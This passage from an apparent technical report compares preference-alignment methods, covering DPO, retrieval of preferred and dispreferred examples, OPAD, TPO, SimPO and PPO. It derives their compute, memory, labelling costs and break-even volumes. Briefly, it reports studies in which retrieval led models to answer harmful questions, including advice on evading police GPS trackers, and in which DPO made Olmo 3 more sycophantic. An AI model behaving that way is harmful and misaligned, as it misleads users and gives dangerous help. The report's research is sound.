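$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t-1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_{t'} \mid x, c, y_{<t'})}{\pi(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}, \qquad p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})\, e^{r_t/\beta}.$$

The second formula has the same form as the ideal model in DPO's derivation, with the prompted model as the reference. But $Z$ sums over the vocabulary instead of every possible response, so the software can apply the formula directly at each step.

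Suppose the principle is "Answer the question first" and only two tokens are possible at the start of the response. "Open" begins the steps for cancelling, and "Before" begins the discount offer. The model gives "Open" a probability of 0.6 with the principle in the prompt and 0.3 without it. If we use only the current token's term and set $\beta = 1$, the weight of "Open" is $0.6 \times 0.6/0.3 = 1.2$ and that of "Before" is $0.4 \times 0.4/0.7 \approx 0.23$. Dividing by their sum gives "Open" a probability of 84%. Setting $\beta = 2$ weakens the adjustment and gives 74%.

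The reward also has a term for the previous token. In the printed formula, this term is the same for every candidate, so it should cancel in $Z$ and have no effect. But Zhu and colleagues found that including it improved results on both models they tested, which suggests that their software computes it differently.

OPAD's reward is a ratio, so at every token it runs the model twice, once with the principle in the prompt and once without it. It then combines the two results into a third distribution, from which it picks the token. The two runs can't share computation because they process different text, so generation takes about twice as long as usual.

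This also makes OPAD harder to install. It needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which companies that rent out closed models often don't provide, and it replaces part of the software that generates text. Halloran tried the original code, an optimised version and several debugged variants, but couldn't get OPAD to work with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, or find the cause. Gemma also needed special settings for some ordinary runs, so its software may have been part of the problem. RAG-Pref worked with all five models in that experiment because it only changes the prompt.

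Even where OPAD runs, it can only amplify a difference that already exists. Zhu and colleagues say that the model must already have enough knowledge to answer well, and that otherwise it needs training. On role-playing tasks, OPAD clearly beat ordinary prompting with a 7-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse than prompting with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Too much amplification also does harm. When they lowered $\beta$ from 2.0 to 0.5 on those tasks, which increases the amplification, OPAD's wins fell from 55.5% of comparisons to 39.0% and its losses rose from 7.3% to 48.8%.

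### The theorem about contrastive information

Halloran offers a theoretical reason for adding dispreferred examples. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. Let $X$ be the query, $Y$ the response, $W$ the retrieved preferred text and $L$ the retrieved dispreferred text, all treated as random. The information that $W$ gives about the response, once the query is known, is the average fall in entropy:

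$$I(Y; W \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, W).$$

Ordinary retrieval provides $I(Y; W \mid X)$ and RAG-Pref provides $I(Y; W, L \mid X)$. Halloran calls the difference "contrastive information", and the theorem states that it is never negative. It is positive whenever the dispreferred examples provide information that the preferred ones don't.

The proof takes one line. By the chain rule for mutual information,

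$$I(Y; W, L \mid X) = I(Y; W \mid X) + I(Y; L \mid X, W).$$

The last term, the contrastive information, is a conditional mutual information, so it can't be negative. Under a second theorem, the total reduction in uncertainty compared with a model that retrieves nothing is at least as large as this term.

The first theorem is mathematically correct, but nothing in it depends on $L$ being dispreferred. If the system retrieved railway timetables instead, the same proof would show that they provide a non-negative amount of information about the response. The proof would also hold if the company swapped the labels on its two stores. The condition for a positive amount, that $L$ carries "non-redundant information" about the response, only restates $I(Y; L \mid X, W) > 0$. Most of the conclusion follows from assuming that the model's response varies with the retrieved text.

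Lower uncertainty does not mean a better response. Suppose the assistant should give the steps for cancelling but is equally likely to offer a discount, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the dispreferred examples make it give the steps 90% of the time, but it falls by the same amount if the examples have the wrong effect and make it offer the discount 90% of the time. OPAD's justification has a similar gap because it assumes that the principle agrees with what people prefer, though Zhu and colleagues state this assumption openly.

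In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models were markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and was still 7.9% when the paragraphs contained no harmful answer.

Halloran argues that the theorem explains this result, because ordinary retrieval can return examples of attacks without any refusals, and the model may then follow the attacks. That could happen with a store of attacks, but it doesn't fit this experiment, which retrieved mostly harmless encyclopaedia paragraphs. An and colleagues found that models sometimes use harmless information in harmful ways, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading them. They suspect that a request to answer from documents differs from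 the requests in safety training, so the refusals the model learned there don't carry over.

The theorem is also difficult to apply to the algorithm. With a fixed store, the query $X$ determines which examples $L$ the search returns. Once $X$ is known, $L$ therefore adds no information in the theorem's sense, and $I(Y; L \mid X, W)$ is exactly zero. To get a positive value, one has to treat the store as random, for instance by averaging over the different datasets the company might have collected. Reading the examples can still change the model's response greatly, but this quantity doesn't measure that effect.

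The second theorem has a related problem because it treats $H(Y \mid X)$ as the model's uncertainty without retrieval. The rule that extra information reduces entropy on average applies only when $H(Y \mid X)$ is computed from the model's behaviour averaged over all the examples it might retrieve. A model with no examples in its prompt needn't behave like that average, so examples could make it less certain.

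### Measuring the share

Halloran estimated how much of RAG-Pref's information is contrastive by comparing the entropy of responses generated without retrieval, with ordinary retrieval, and with RAG-Pref. The estimates came from perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about each token it writes. The tests ran five versions of Llama-3-8B on two sets of general questions, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The contrastive share ranged from 16.3% to 61.8%, with averages of 29.3% and 31.9% on the two benchmarks.

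These contrastive shares don't track improvement. On MT-Bench, which grades responses out of 10, the two models with the highest shares (50.0% and 40.4%) each gained 0.04 points when Halloran added dispreferred examples to ordinary retrieval, while the model with the lowest share (18.5%) gained 0.10. These differences are tiny and come from five models, so they don't show that contrastive information is harmful. But if the share were a useful measure of its benefit, models with higher shares should have gained more.

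Halloran also suggests that ordinary retrieval sometimes lowers performance because it lacks contrastive information. The evidence is that the highest share, 61.8%, came from a model that ordinary retrieval had made worse on one of the scores. But ordinary retrieval reduced a score in one other case on these benchmarks, for the MT-Bench model with the lowest share.

Dispreferred examples could still be useful even with a low share. Whether an assistant refuses a request or complies may depend on the first few tokens of its response. Examples that change only those tokens could reverse the decision while barely affecting an average over the whole text.

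## Estimating the cost from first principles

Most of the cost of DPO training and of retrieval's longer prompts comes from passing tokens through a model, so a company can estimate both costs before trying either method. We count the cost in operations, each a single multiplication or addition.

### The cost of one token

Let $N$ now stand for the number of weights in the model. In the forward pass, the model processes a token with about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or $2N$ operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this estimate and triples it to $6N$ for training, which also needs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains why the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. At each layer, the software computes one gradient for the weights and another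 for the inputs, and each takes about as much work as that layer's forward pass.

These figures leave out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted work grows with the length of the text. As a fraction of $2N$, it is roughly $n/12d$ for a text of $n$ tokens, where $d$ is the model's width, the length of the vector it carries for each token. At a width of 5,120, typical of a model with 14 billion weights, it adds about 0.5% for a text of 300 tokens and 1.6% for one of 1,000, which is small enough to ignore in a rough estimate.

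### What DPO training costs

DPO's loss needs the probabilities of both responses under both copies of the model. The copy in training costs $6N$ operations per token. The frozen reference model only needs a forward pass, which adds $2N$. If the dataset contains $T$ tokens and training makes $E$ passes through it, called epochs, the total is

$$C_{\text{train}} = 8NTE.$$

$T$ covers both responses in every pair. It also counts each prompt twice, because the software normally runs each response with its own copy of the prompt.

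One of Halloran's experiments provides realistic inputs: a model with 14 billion weights, 4,410 pairs and 15 epochs. If each pair has 600 tokens, split into two sequences of 300, one epoch processes about 2.65 million tokens and the whole run about 39.7 million. At $8N$ operations per token, training takes about $4.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

The reference model accounts for a quarter of that. Computing its scores for the responses once, in advance, reduces its share from 15 passes to one. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training program, lists this option as off by default.

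LoRA saves a different part of the work, because its frozen weights need no gradients of their own. Gradients must still pass back through those weights to reach the added matrices in earlier layers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning. For a square block of width 4,096 and added matrices of rank 16, its formula gives 67.4%. The copy being trained therefore needs about $4N$ operations per token instead of $6N$.

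| Version | Operations per token, each epoch | One-off operations per token | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, reference model run every epoch | $8N$ | none | $4.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Full fine-tuning, reference scores stored | $6N$ | $2N$ | $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| LoRA, reference model run every epoch | $6N$ | none | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| LoRA, reference scores stored | $4N$ | $2N$ | $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ |

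The saving is only worthwhile if LoRA learns the preferences as well as full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when applied to all layers, but their experiments covered supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not DPO.

The backward pass needs activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. Software commonly saves memory by discarding most of them and recomputing them when needed. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the recomputation as one more forward pass, which adds $2N$ operations per token, or $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ in the example. Hugging Face's program recomputes activations by default, so full fine-tuning with its default settings takes $10N$ operations per token rather than $8N$.

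### What DPO training needs in memory

Memory determines which of these versions a company can run. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual memory requirement for mixed-precision training, where the model computes with 16-bit numbers but keeps more precise copies of some values. Each weight needs 2 bytes for itself, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) splits those 12 bytes into 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages kept by Adam, a standard optimiser.

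At 16 bytes each, 14 billion weights take up 224 gigabytes, and DPO's reference model adds another 28. The LoRA column below assumes the added matrices contain 70 million numbers, roughly what rank 16 gives when applied to every layer.

| Item | Bytes per trained weight | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 28 GB | 28.1 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 28 GB | 0.1 GB |
| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | 56 GB | 0.3 GB |
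| Adam's running averages | 8 | 112 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Separate reference model | n/a | 28 GB | none |
| Activations, mostly recomputed | n/a | 2.4 GB | 2.4 GB |
| Total | | 254 GB | 31.5 GB |

Activations are the only item that grows with the amount of text processed at once, because the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser doesn't depend on text length or batch size (*Infra Math for LLM Training*, 2025). The 2.4-gigabyte figure assumes a batch of eight pairs, a model with 48 layers of width 5,120, and software that stores only the input to each layer. Recomputing the rest takes some further working space.

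LoRA needs no separate reference model, since the software can switch off the added matrices for the reference pass with a function such as PyTorch's *disable_adapter*. Storing the reference scores in advance similarly removes the need to keep a reference model loaded during full fine-tuning. In the example, this replaces 28 gigabytes of weights with 8,820 numbers, one for each response.

*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts the 16 bytes per weight to 7 by storing the optimiser's values in fewer bits, and reports no loss of model quality. That would reduce the 224 gigabytes to 98, which is still too much for most single GPUs, the processors that run these models. Halloran trained the 14-billion-weight model in 13.3 hours on one GPU with 48 gigabytes. By this estimate, LoRA would have fitted on that GPU, but full fine-tuning would not.

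### What retrieval costs

Retrieval requires embedding the store once in advance. If the encoder has 100 million weights, it needs $2 \times 10^8$ operations per token, so embedding all 2.65 million tokens takes about $5.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, roughly 0.01% of the operations needed for training. RAG-Pref would need somewhat fewer because it stores only the responses, without their prompts.

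The system then embeds each query, searches the store and gives the model a longer prompt. Embedding a query of 50 tokens takes $10^{10}$ operations. Comparing it with 8,820 stored vectors of 768 numbers each takes about $1.4 \times 10^7$, even without an index. Reading 1,000 extra tokens takes the 14-billion-weight model $2N \times 1{,}000 = 2.8 \times 10^{13}$ operations, thousands of times as many as the other two steps together. Shortening the examples would therefore save far more computation than speeding up the search, which takes a negligible share of the total. RAG-Pref's security tests used four examples per prompt, so 1,000 tokens allows 250 for each.

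The model does most of this computation once per query, however long its response is. JAX's *All About Transformer Inference* explains that the model first reads the prompt and saves a set of vectors for each token in a cache. It then uses the cache for every token it writes, without processing the prompt again. Each new token must still attend to the extra 1,000 tokens, but over a 300-token response this adds only about 1% to the $2.8 \times 10^{13}$.

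In a 14-billion-weight model that caches 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, 1,000 extra tokens take up about 0.2 gigabytes of memory until the response is finished. A server answering 50 customers at once would need about 10 gigabytes more. The vectors for the whole store take up only about 27 megabytes.

A model tuned with DPO avoids these costs even if the company trained it with LoRA, because the company can merge the added matrices into the original weights before deployment (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*).

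### Deriving the break-even volume

After $V$ responses, DPO has cost $C_{\text{train}} + V c_{\text{DPO}}$ and retrieval has cost $C_{\text{index}} + V c_{\text{ret}}$, where the small $c$'s are costs per response. The two totals are equal at

$$V^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{index}}}{c_{\text{ret}} - c_{\text{DPO}}}.$$

Both methods have to read the query and write a response, so if the responses are equally long, those costs cancel in the denominator. What remains is almost entirely the cost of the $A$ tokens that retrieval adds to the prompt, $2NA$. The cost of the index is small enough to ignore, which leaves

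$$V^* \approx \frac{8NTE}{2NA} = \frac{4TE}{A}.$$

Counted in operations, a model with 7 billion weights and one with 70 billion reach break-even after the same number of responses, provided that they use the same data and prompts. This is because a larger model increases the operations needed for training and for each extra prompt token in the same proportion.

In the example, $V^*$ is $4 \times 39.7$ million divided by 1,000, or close to 160,000 responses. The result is very sensitive to the number of epochs and the length of the retrieved examples:

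| | 250 extra tokens | 1,000 extra tokens | 4,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 42,000 | 11,000 | 2,600 |
| 3 epochs | 127,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 15 epochs | 635,000 | 159,000 | 40,000 |

Fifteen epochs is a lot for DPO. Hugging Face's default is three, though the amount of training in published runs varies widely. RAG-Pref would add about 4,000 tokens with the 16 examples it used on general benchmarks, again assuming 250 tokens each. At the other extreme, then, a company that trains for one epoch and would otherwise retrieve that much text breaks even after only 2,600 responses.

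The choice of training technique matters less. LoRA with stored reference scores lowers the break-even volume in the main example from 159,000 to 82,000, while full fine-tuning with recomputed activations raises it to 198,000. Failed runs can have a larger effect. If the company needs five training runs to find settings that work, all five belong in $C_{\text{train}}$ and the break-even volume is five times as high.

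Response length can also change the break-even volume. If labellers prefer longer responses, and this makes the tuned model's responses 100 tokens longer than those from retrieval, $c_{\text{DPO}}$ rises by a tenth of the cost of retrieval's extra prompt, and the break-even volume rises to about 176,000. If they are 1,000 tokens longer, DPO never breaks even.

Using a fixed set of examples instead of searching for each query changes the estimate much more. If every prompt begins with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can cache them once and reuse the cache for all customers. Each response then adds only the small cost of attending to those tokens, and DPO would need more than ten million responses to recover its training cost. RAG-Pref can't save as much this way because its examples change with the query.

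The same number of operations can take different amounts of time and money, depending on the hardware's actual speed. EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the number of operations as that speed multiplied by the running time. The speed depends on the kind of work. According to an article in ACM Queue, a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its response one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Training also processes whole sequences in parallel, so the operation count is a fair guide for comparing DPO with retrieved prompts. It is a worse guide for methods that make the model write more.

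### When preferences change

Suppose the company changes its preferences from time to time and trains again from the original model after each change. Over $K$ versions and $V$ responses in total, DPO costs $K C_{\text{train}} + V c_{\text{DPO}}$. If the company also rebuilds its index each time, retrieval costs $K C_{\text{index}} + V c_{\text{ret}}$. DPO is cheaper only if

$$\frac{V}{K} > V^*.$$

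DPO therefore uses less compute than retrieval only if the average number of responses per version exceeds the break-even volume, however high the total. If the support assistant gives 2,000 responses a day, it reaches the example's break-even volume after about 80 days. If the refund policy changes every 30 days, each version gives only 60,000 responses. Over 12 such versions the assistant gives 720,000 responses, more than four times the break-even volume for a single training run, but DPO would use about $5.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations on training, while retrieval would use only $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ on longer prompts.

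Training with less compute can reverse this. Three epochs of LoRA with stored reference scores would break even after about 18,500 responses, or nine days. The company could also continue from the last tuned model and train only on the pairs that have changed, in which case $T$ counts only those pairs. The model may then keep some of the old preference, since DPO has no step that removes what it learned from earlier pairs. Rebuilding the whole index takes about as much compute as answering 19 queries, so frequent preference changes add little to the compute retrieval needs.

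### Test-time preference optimisation

The most widely quoted comparison of this kind concerns a much more expensive alternative to DPO. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, proposed TPO, a training-free method that retrieves nothing. It has the model write several responses to a query, scores them with a reward model, and asks the model to improve on the best one. In the main experiments, TPO works like this:

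1. The model writes five responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The model compares the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and explains in words why the first is better.
3. It turns that explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It writes five new responses that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores those too.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run once more, using the best and worst of all the responses so far. The system returns the highest-scoring response.

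Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training. TPO avoids tuning the language model, but its preferences come from a reward model already trained on preference data.

In the comparison of TPO with DPO, both methods started from the same 70-billion-parameter SFT model and used the same reward model. For DPO, five responses were sampled for each UltraFeedback prompt, and the highest-scoring was paired with the lowest-scoring. The paper calls this on-policy, but the pairs were fixed before training began, so it is offline in the sense used here.

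| Benchmark | SFT model | After DPO | With TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 16.8% | 23.1% | 40.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 27.8% | 32.3% | 33.0% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 44.1% | 50.4% | 69.7% |
| XSTest, correct refusals and answers | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| MATH-500, correct answers | 61.8% | 63.4% | 71.2% |

TPO did better on every row, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses, TPO led by 17.4 points before adjusting for length and by 0.7 after. Most of the raw lead therefore probably reflects the judge model's bias towards longer responses. TPO also scored higher on two other tests, but these used the same reward model that had selected TPO's responses. The mathematics result is the most convincing because making a wrong answer longer does not make it correct, although TPO chose from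 15 responses while the DPO model gave one.

Choosing from more responses doesn't explain all of the gain. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, TPO with 15 responses beat picking the best of 30 in 65.2% of cases and the best of 60 in 57.5%. Including a low-scoring response for contrast also seems to help, since reward scores improved less from the second round onwards when the model revised its best response without one.

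The inference-time method needs a capable model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reward scores fell from round to round, which Li and colleagues attribute to the smaller model being worse at following instructions. DPO may therefore be the only one of the two methods that works for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The paper on test-time preference optimisation (TPO) estimates that DPO training takes about 72,840 PFLOPs and TPO about 9.3 PFLOPs per query, where one PFLOP is $10^{15}$ operations. It describes the second figure as less than 0.01% of the first (it is nearer 0.013%) and concludes that TPO needs a tiny fraction of DPO's computation. But this compares a single query with a training run that serves every future query. TPO will have used as much computation as DPO training after about 7,800 queries, or about four days at 2,000 queries a day.

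The formula gives a training figure within 1% of the published one if each pair is counted as a single sequence of the maximum length. The run used 64,000 pairs with a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, which at $8N$ operations per token comes to about 73,400 PFLOPs. Each pair contains two sequences, so the true count would be twice as high if both were that long, but many responses are much shorter. The published figure also appears to leave out the compute used to sample the 320,000 responses from which the pairs came. Even if the true total were double the published figure, TPO would use as much within 16,000 queries.

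TPO uses a lot of compute per query because the model writes so much. A 70-billion-weight model uses about 0.08 PFLOPs for an ordinary exchange with a 50-token query and a 500-token response, and TPO uses roughly 120 times as much. The user also waits longer. The model can write the five responses in a round in parallel, but it must write the first responses, two explanations, two sets of instructions and two rounds of new responses in seven successive stages before the answer appears.

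Retrieval takes far less compute than this. With the same model, processing 1,000 extra prompt tokens takes 0.14 PFLOPs, so it would take about 520,000 queries to reach the 72,840 PFLOPs. TPO's break-even volume is therefore a poor guide to retrieval's, although neither method requires training.

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) extends TPO with a method called TSAN. TSAN takes the four highest-scoring responses, has the model analyse the strengths of each, and combines them into a new one, whereas TPO contrasts the best response with the worst. The model then criticises the result and writes further versions, for three to five rounds.

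They tested TSAN on the same 70-billion-weight models, compressed to about 4 bits per weight. After three rounds, TSAN beat the DPO model on all seven measures, including 28.2% against 25.8% on MATH-500. TSAN did better than TPO on Arena-Hard and XSTest, but TPO did better in mathematics, with 32.0%, and had the higher unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. All these models scored far below the uncompressed ones that Li and colleagues tested, so the scores in the two papers aren't comparable. TSAN also improved the reward scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on which TPO had failed.

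Mo and colleagues put TSAN's compute at 11.78 PFLOPs per query, about 27% more than TPO's, and compare it with the same 72,840 PFLOPs for DPO training. At that rate, TSAN would use as much compute as DPO training after about 6,200 queries.

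## What published DPO runs have used

Most of the best-documented public DPO runs train for one epoch on 60,000 to 260,000 preference pairs. The example behind the estimates above uses far fewer pairs and many more epochs. For a model with 8 billion weights, a run of the published kind takes roughly 20 to 100 GPU-hours. Labelling the pairs and searching for good settings can easily cost more than the run itself.

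### The first runs and a public recipe

Rafailov and colleagues worked at a smaller scale in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. People had already labelled the summaries and dialogues they used, while a classifier labelled the film reviews. The film review experiment alone took 22 training runs to compare DPO with other methods.

Later that year, Hugging Face trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4 instead of people. Hugging Face's version of the dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, contains 61,135 pairs.

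Hugging Face also published a cheaper recipe, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, whose log of falling probabilities appeared earlier. It runs QLoRA on eight devices for one pass through the data. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, peaks at 0.000005. Each device processes four pairs at a time, and the weights change after every two rounds, so each update uses 64 pairs. The whole run takes about 955 updates. The loss on held-back pairs fell from 0.679 at step 100 to 0.549 at step 700 and then barely moved, partly because the learning rate was falling towards zero. The model's public page doesn't give the type of GPU or the training time.

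### Measured GPU-hours

A much larger set of runs gives an idea of the time. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They used H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, and made one pass through either UltraFeedback or Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a newer and larger dataset. Dividing their total training hours by the number of combinations gives a rough average for one run:

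| Model size | UltraFeedback, 60,000 pairs | Dolci, 258,622 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6 GPU-hours | 23 GPU-hours |
| 1.7 billion | 5 GPU-hours | 32 GPU-hours |
| 4 billion | 8 GPU-hours | 99 GPU-hours |
| 8 billion | 19 GPU-hours | 105 GPU-hours |
| 14 billion | 18 GPU-hours | 165 GPU-hours |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the 8-billion-weight model costs about $38 to train on UltraFeedback, and the 14-billion-weight model about $330 on Dolci.

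The hours rise more slowly than model size, although operation counts would suggest a proportional rise. On Dolci, the largest model has 23 times as many weights as the smallest but took seven times as long. The way the software divides the work also seems to affect the hours. The 4-billion-weight model took nearly three times as long per pair on Dolci as on UltraFeedback. The Dolci run allowed longer texts, but it also split the model's weights across eight GPUs, whereas in the UltraFeedback run each GPU kept a full copy.

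Teams with few GPUs can train for longer instead. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes DPO runs for models adapted to Wolof, a West African language. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on two H100s, and the largest models took eight days, or about 384 GPU-hours, to make two passes through the data.

### DPO's share of a large pipeline

Larger open releases usually place DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this order for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Their final reinforcement learning stage uses rewards for answers that a program can check.

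The DPO stage uses much less data than SFT. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) trained its 7-billion-parameter model for two epochs on 2.15 million SFT examples using 64 GPUs, then for one epoch on 259,922 preference pairs using 32 GPUs.

Olmo 3 has an unusually detailed cost breakdown. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that their reasoning model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, at a cost of about $2.75 million. Post-training, meaning SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together, took about nine of those days. The reported GPU numbers and times imply these amounts:

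| Stage | GPUs and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, four learning rates | 4 × 256 GPUs for 36 hours | 36,864 |
| DPO, one learning rate | 64 GPUs for up to 18 hours | up to 1,152 |
| Extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 | 224 GPUs for 21 days | 112,896 |

The breakdown lists 18 hours for all the DPO learning rates together but omits how many there were. If there were four, as in SFT, DPO used at most 4,608 GPU-hours, about 2% of what the cluster could supply in nine days. Sixteen jobs at once would have filled the cluster, so DPO's share can't have been much above 8%. Neither percentage includes evaluation or the time lost to cluster instability, which stretched the DPO stage over several days.

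For that small share, DPO raised a 7-billion-weight version's average on ten benchmarks from 70.1% after SFT to 72.7%. Adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9%, and adding both raised it to 74.1%. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning may be noise, but DPO was clearly worth using.

### Costs of PPO and SimPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues compared with DPO. A standard set-up uses four models: the one in training, its frozen reference, a frozen reward model, and a value model that learns to predict rewards. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, needs only the model in training. Its loss for one pair is

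$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response should win. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token, so the loss contains no reference model.

The rules used earlier for memory and operations give a rough comparison. It assumes full fine-tuning, 14 billion weights in every model, and one update per generated response in PPO:

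| Method | Memory before activations | Operations per response token |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 224 GB | $6N$ |
| DPO | 252 GB | $8N$ |
| PPO | 504 GB | about $20N$ |

SimPO uses 11% less memory and a quarter fewer operations than DPO. Storing DPO's reference scores in advance removes the memory difference, but it doesn't save any operations in a single-epoch run, because the reference model still has to process every response once. With LoRA, the two methods need about the same memory even without storing the scores.

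PPO's $20N$ consists of $2N$ to generate each token, $6N$ to assess it with the other three models and $12N$ to train two models. It leaves out the earlier training of the reward model. Smaller reward and value models would reduce the total, but PPO would still need new responses throughout training, and generating them uses GPUs inefficiently. Ettinger and colleagues used about 41% of their GPUs' arithmetic capacity when pretraining the 32-billion-weight model. In a test of their reinforcement learning software, the GPUs generating responses used about 1%, even after improvements had more than tripled their speed. One pass through the reinforcement learning data for the 7-billion-weight model still took seven days on five nodes (machines with several GPUs each). Olmo's algorithm isn't PPO and its responses are very long, so these figures are better evidence about the GPU time needed to generate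 responses than about PPO itself.

DPO also used fewer GPUs than reinforcement learning in a much smaller pipeline. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the training of the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, using eight A100 GPUs for DPO and 16 for each stage of reinforcement learning, including four that only generated responses.

DPO outperformed PPO in the original comparison, even though PPO uses more resources. Against human-written summaries, DPO had a win rate of 61% and PPO 57%. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to PPO's 58% of the time. However, the models were small, and DPO's inventors ran the tests.

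### What the labels cost

Human labels can cost far more than training. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract with human labellers at $500,000, which would pay for about 13,000 training runs of the 8-billion-weight model on UltraFeedback.

AI labels are far cheaper than human labels. As a rough estimate for 60,000 pairs, a person who takes four minutes per comparison and costs $30 an hour produces labels at $2 each, or $120,000 for the dataset. A model that reads 1,000 tokens per pair and writes a 100-token verdict costs 0.3 cents per label, or $180 for the dataset, assuming prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Generating two 300-token responses for each prompt takes 36 million tokens, which adds $360 at the same price. Even AI-labelled data therefore costs more than one $38 training run.

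Generation becomes the larger expense when responses contain long reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues built their reasoning dataset from 200,000 prompts. If each preferred response were 10,000 tokens long, these responses alone would cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. A developer who runs an open model on its own hardware may pay less.

Olmo 3's developers used a method called delta learning, which needs no preference labels. For each prompt, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the dispreferred one, on the assumption that the larger model's response was better. Further SFT on the larger model's responses made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it. The developers also used delta learning to make about half of the 260,000 pairs for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning. GPT models judged most of the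 rest.

Training on cheap preference data can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the delta-learning pairs alone.

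The data for a retrieval store built from the same pairs costs the same, so a company that pays $120,000 for human labels will need nearly the same initial budget for DPO or retrieval. Retrieval saves money on data only if it works with fewer pairs. That is plausible when customers ask about a few familiar topics, but less so when the store has to cover everything they might ask.

Bad labels may do more harm in a retrieval store than in DPO training data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, the dispreferred response scored at least as high as the preferred one. DPO averages over thousands of pairs, so some of these errors cancel out, whereas a retrieved example goes straight into the prompt. If a quarter of the pairs are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of two retrieved "preferred" responses comes from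 a wrong pair is $1 - 0.75^2$, or 44%. With eight responses, it is 90%. Many of the responses from wrong pairs may still be good enough to imitate.

### Training on fewer pairs

A company that already has a large dataset may not need all of it. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, selected 30,000 pairs from five safety datasets with 259,000 pairs in total, or 11.6%. Their method looks for pairs that teach different things:

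1. A frozen model reads both responses in each pair. The software averages the model's internal vectors over each response and subtracts one average from the other.
2. It finds the main directions in which these differences vary in the largest dataset, then adds directions that are specific to the other datasets.
3. It describes each pair by how strongly it points in each direction.
4. It adds pairs one at a time, favouring those with a strong signal that differs from the pairs already chosen.

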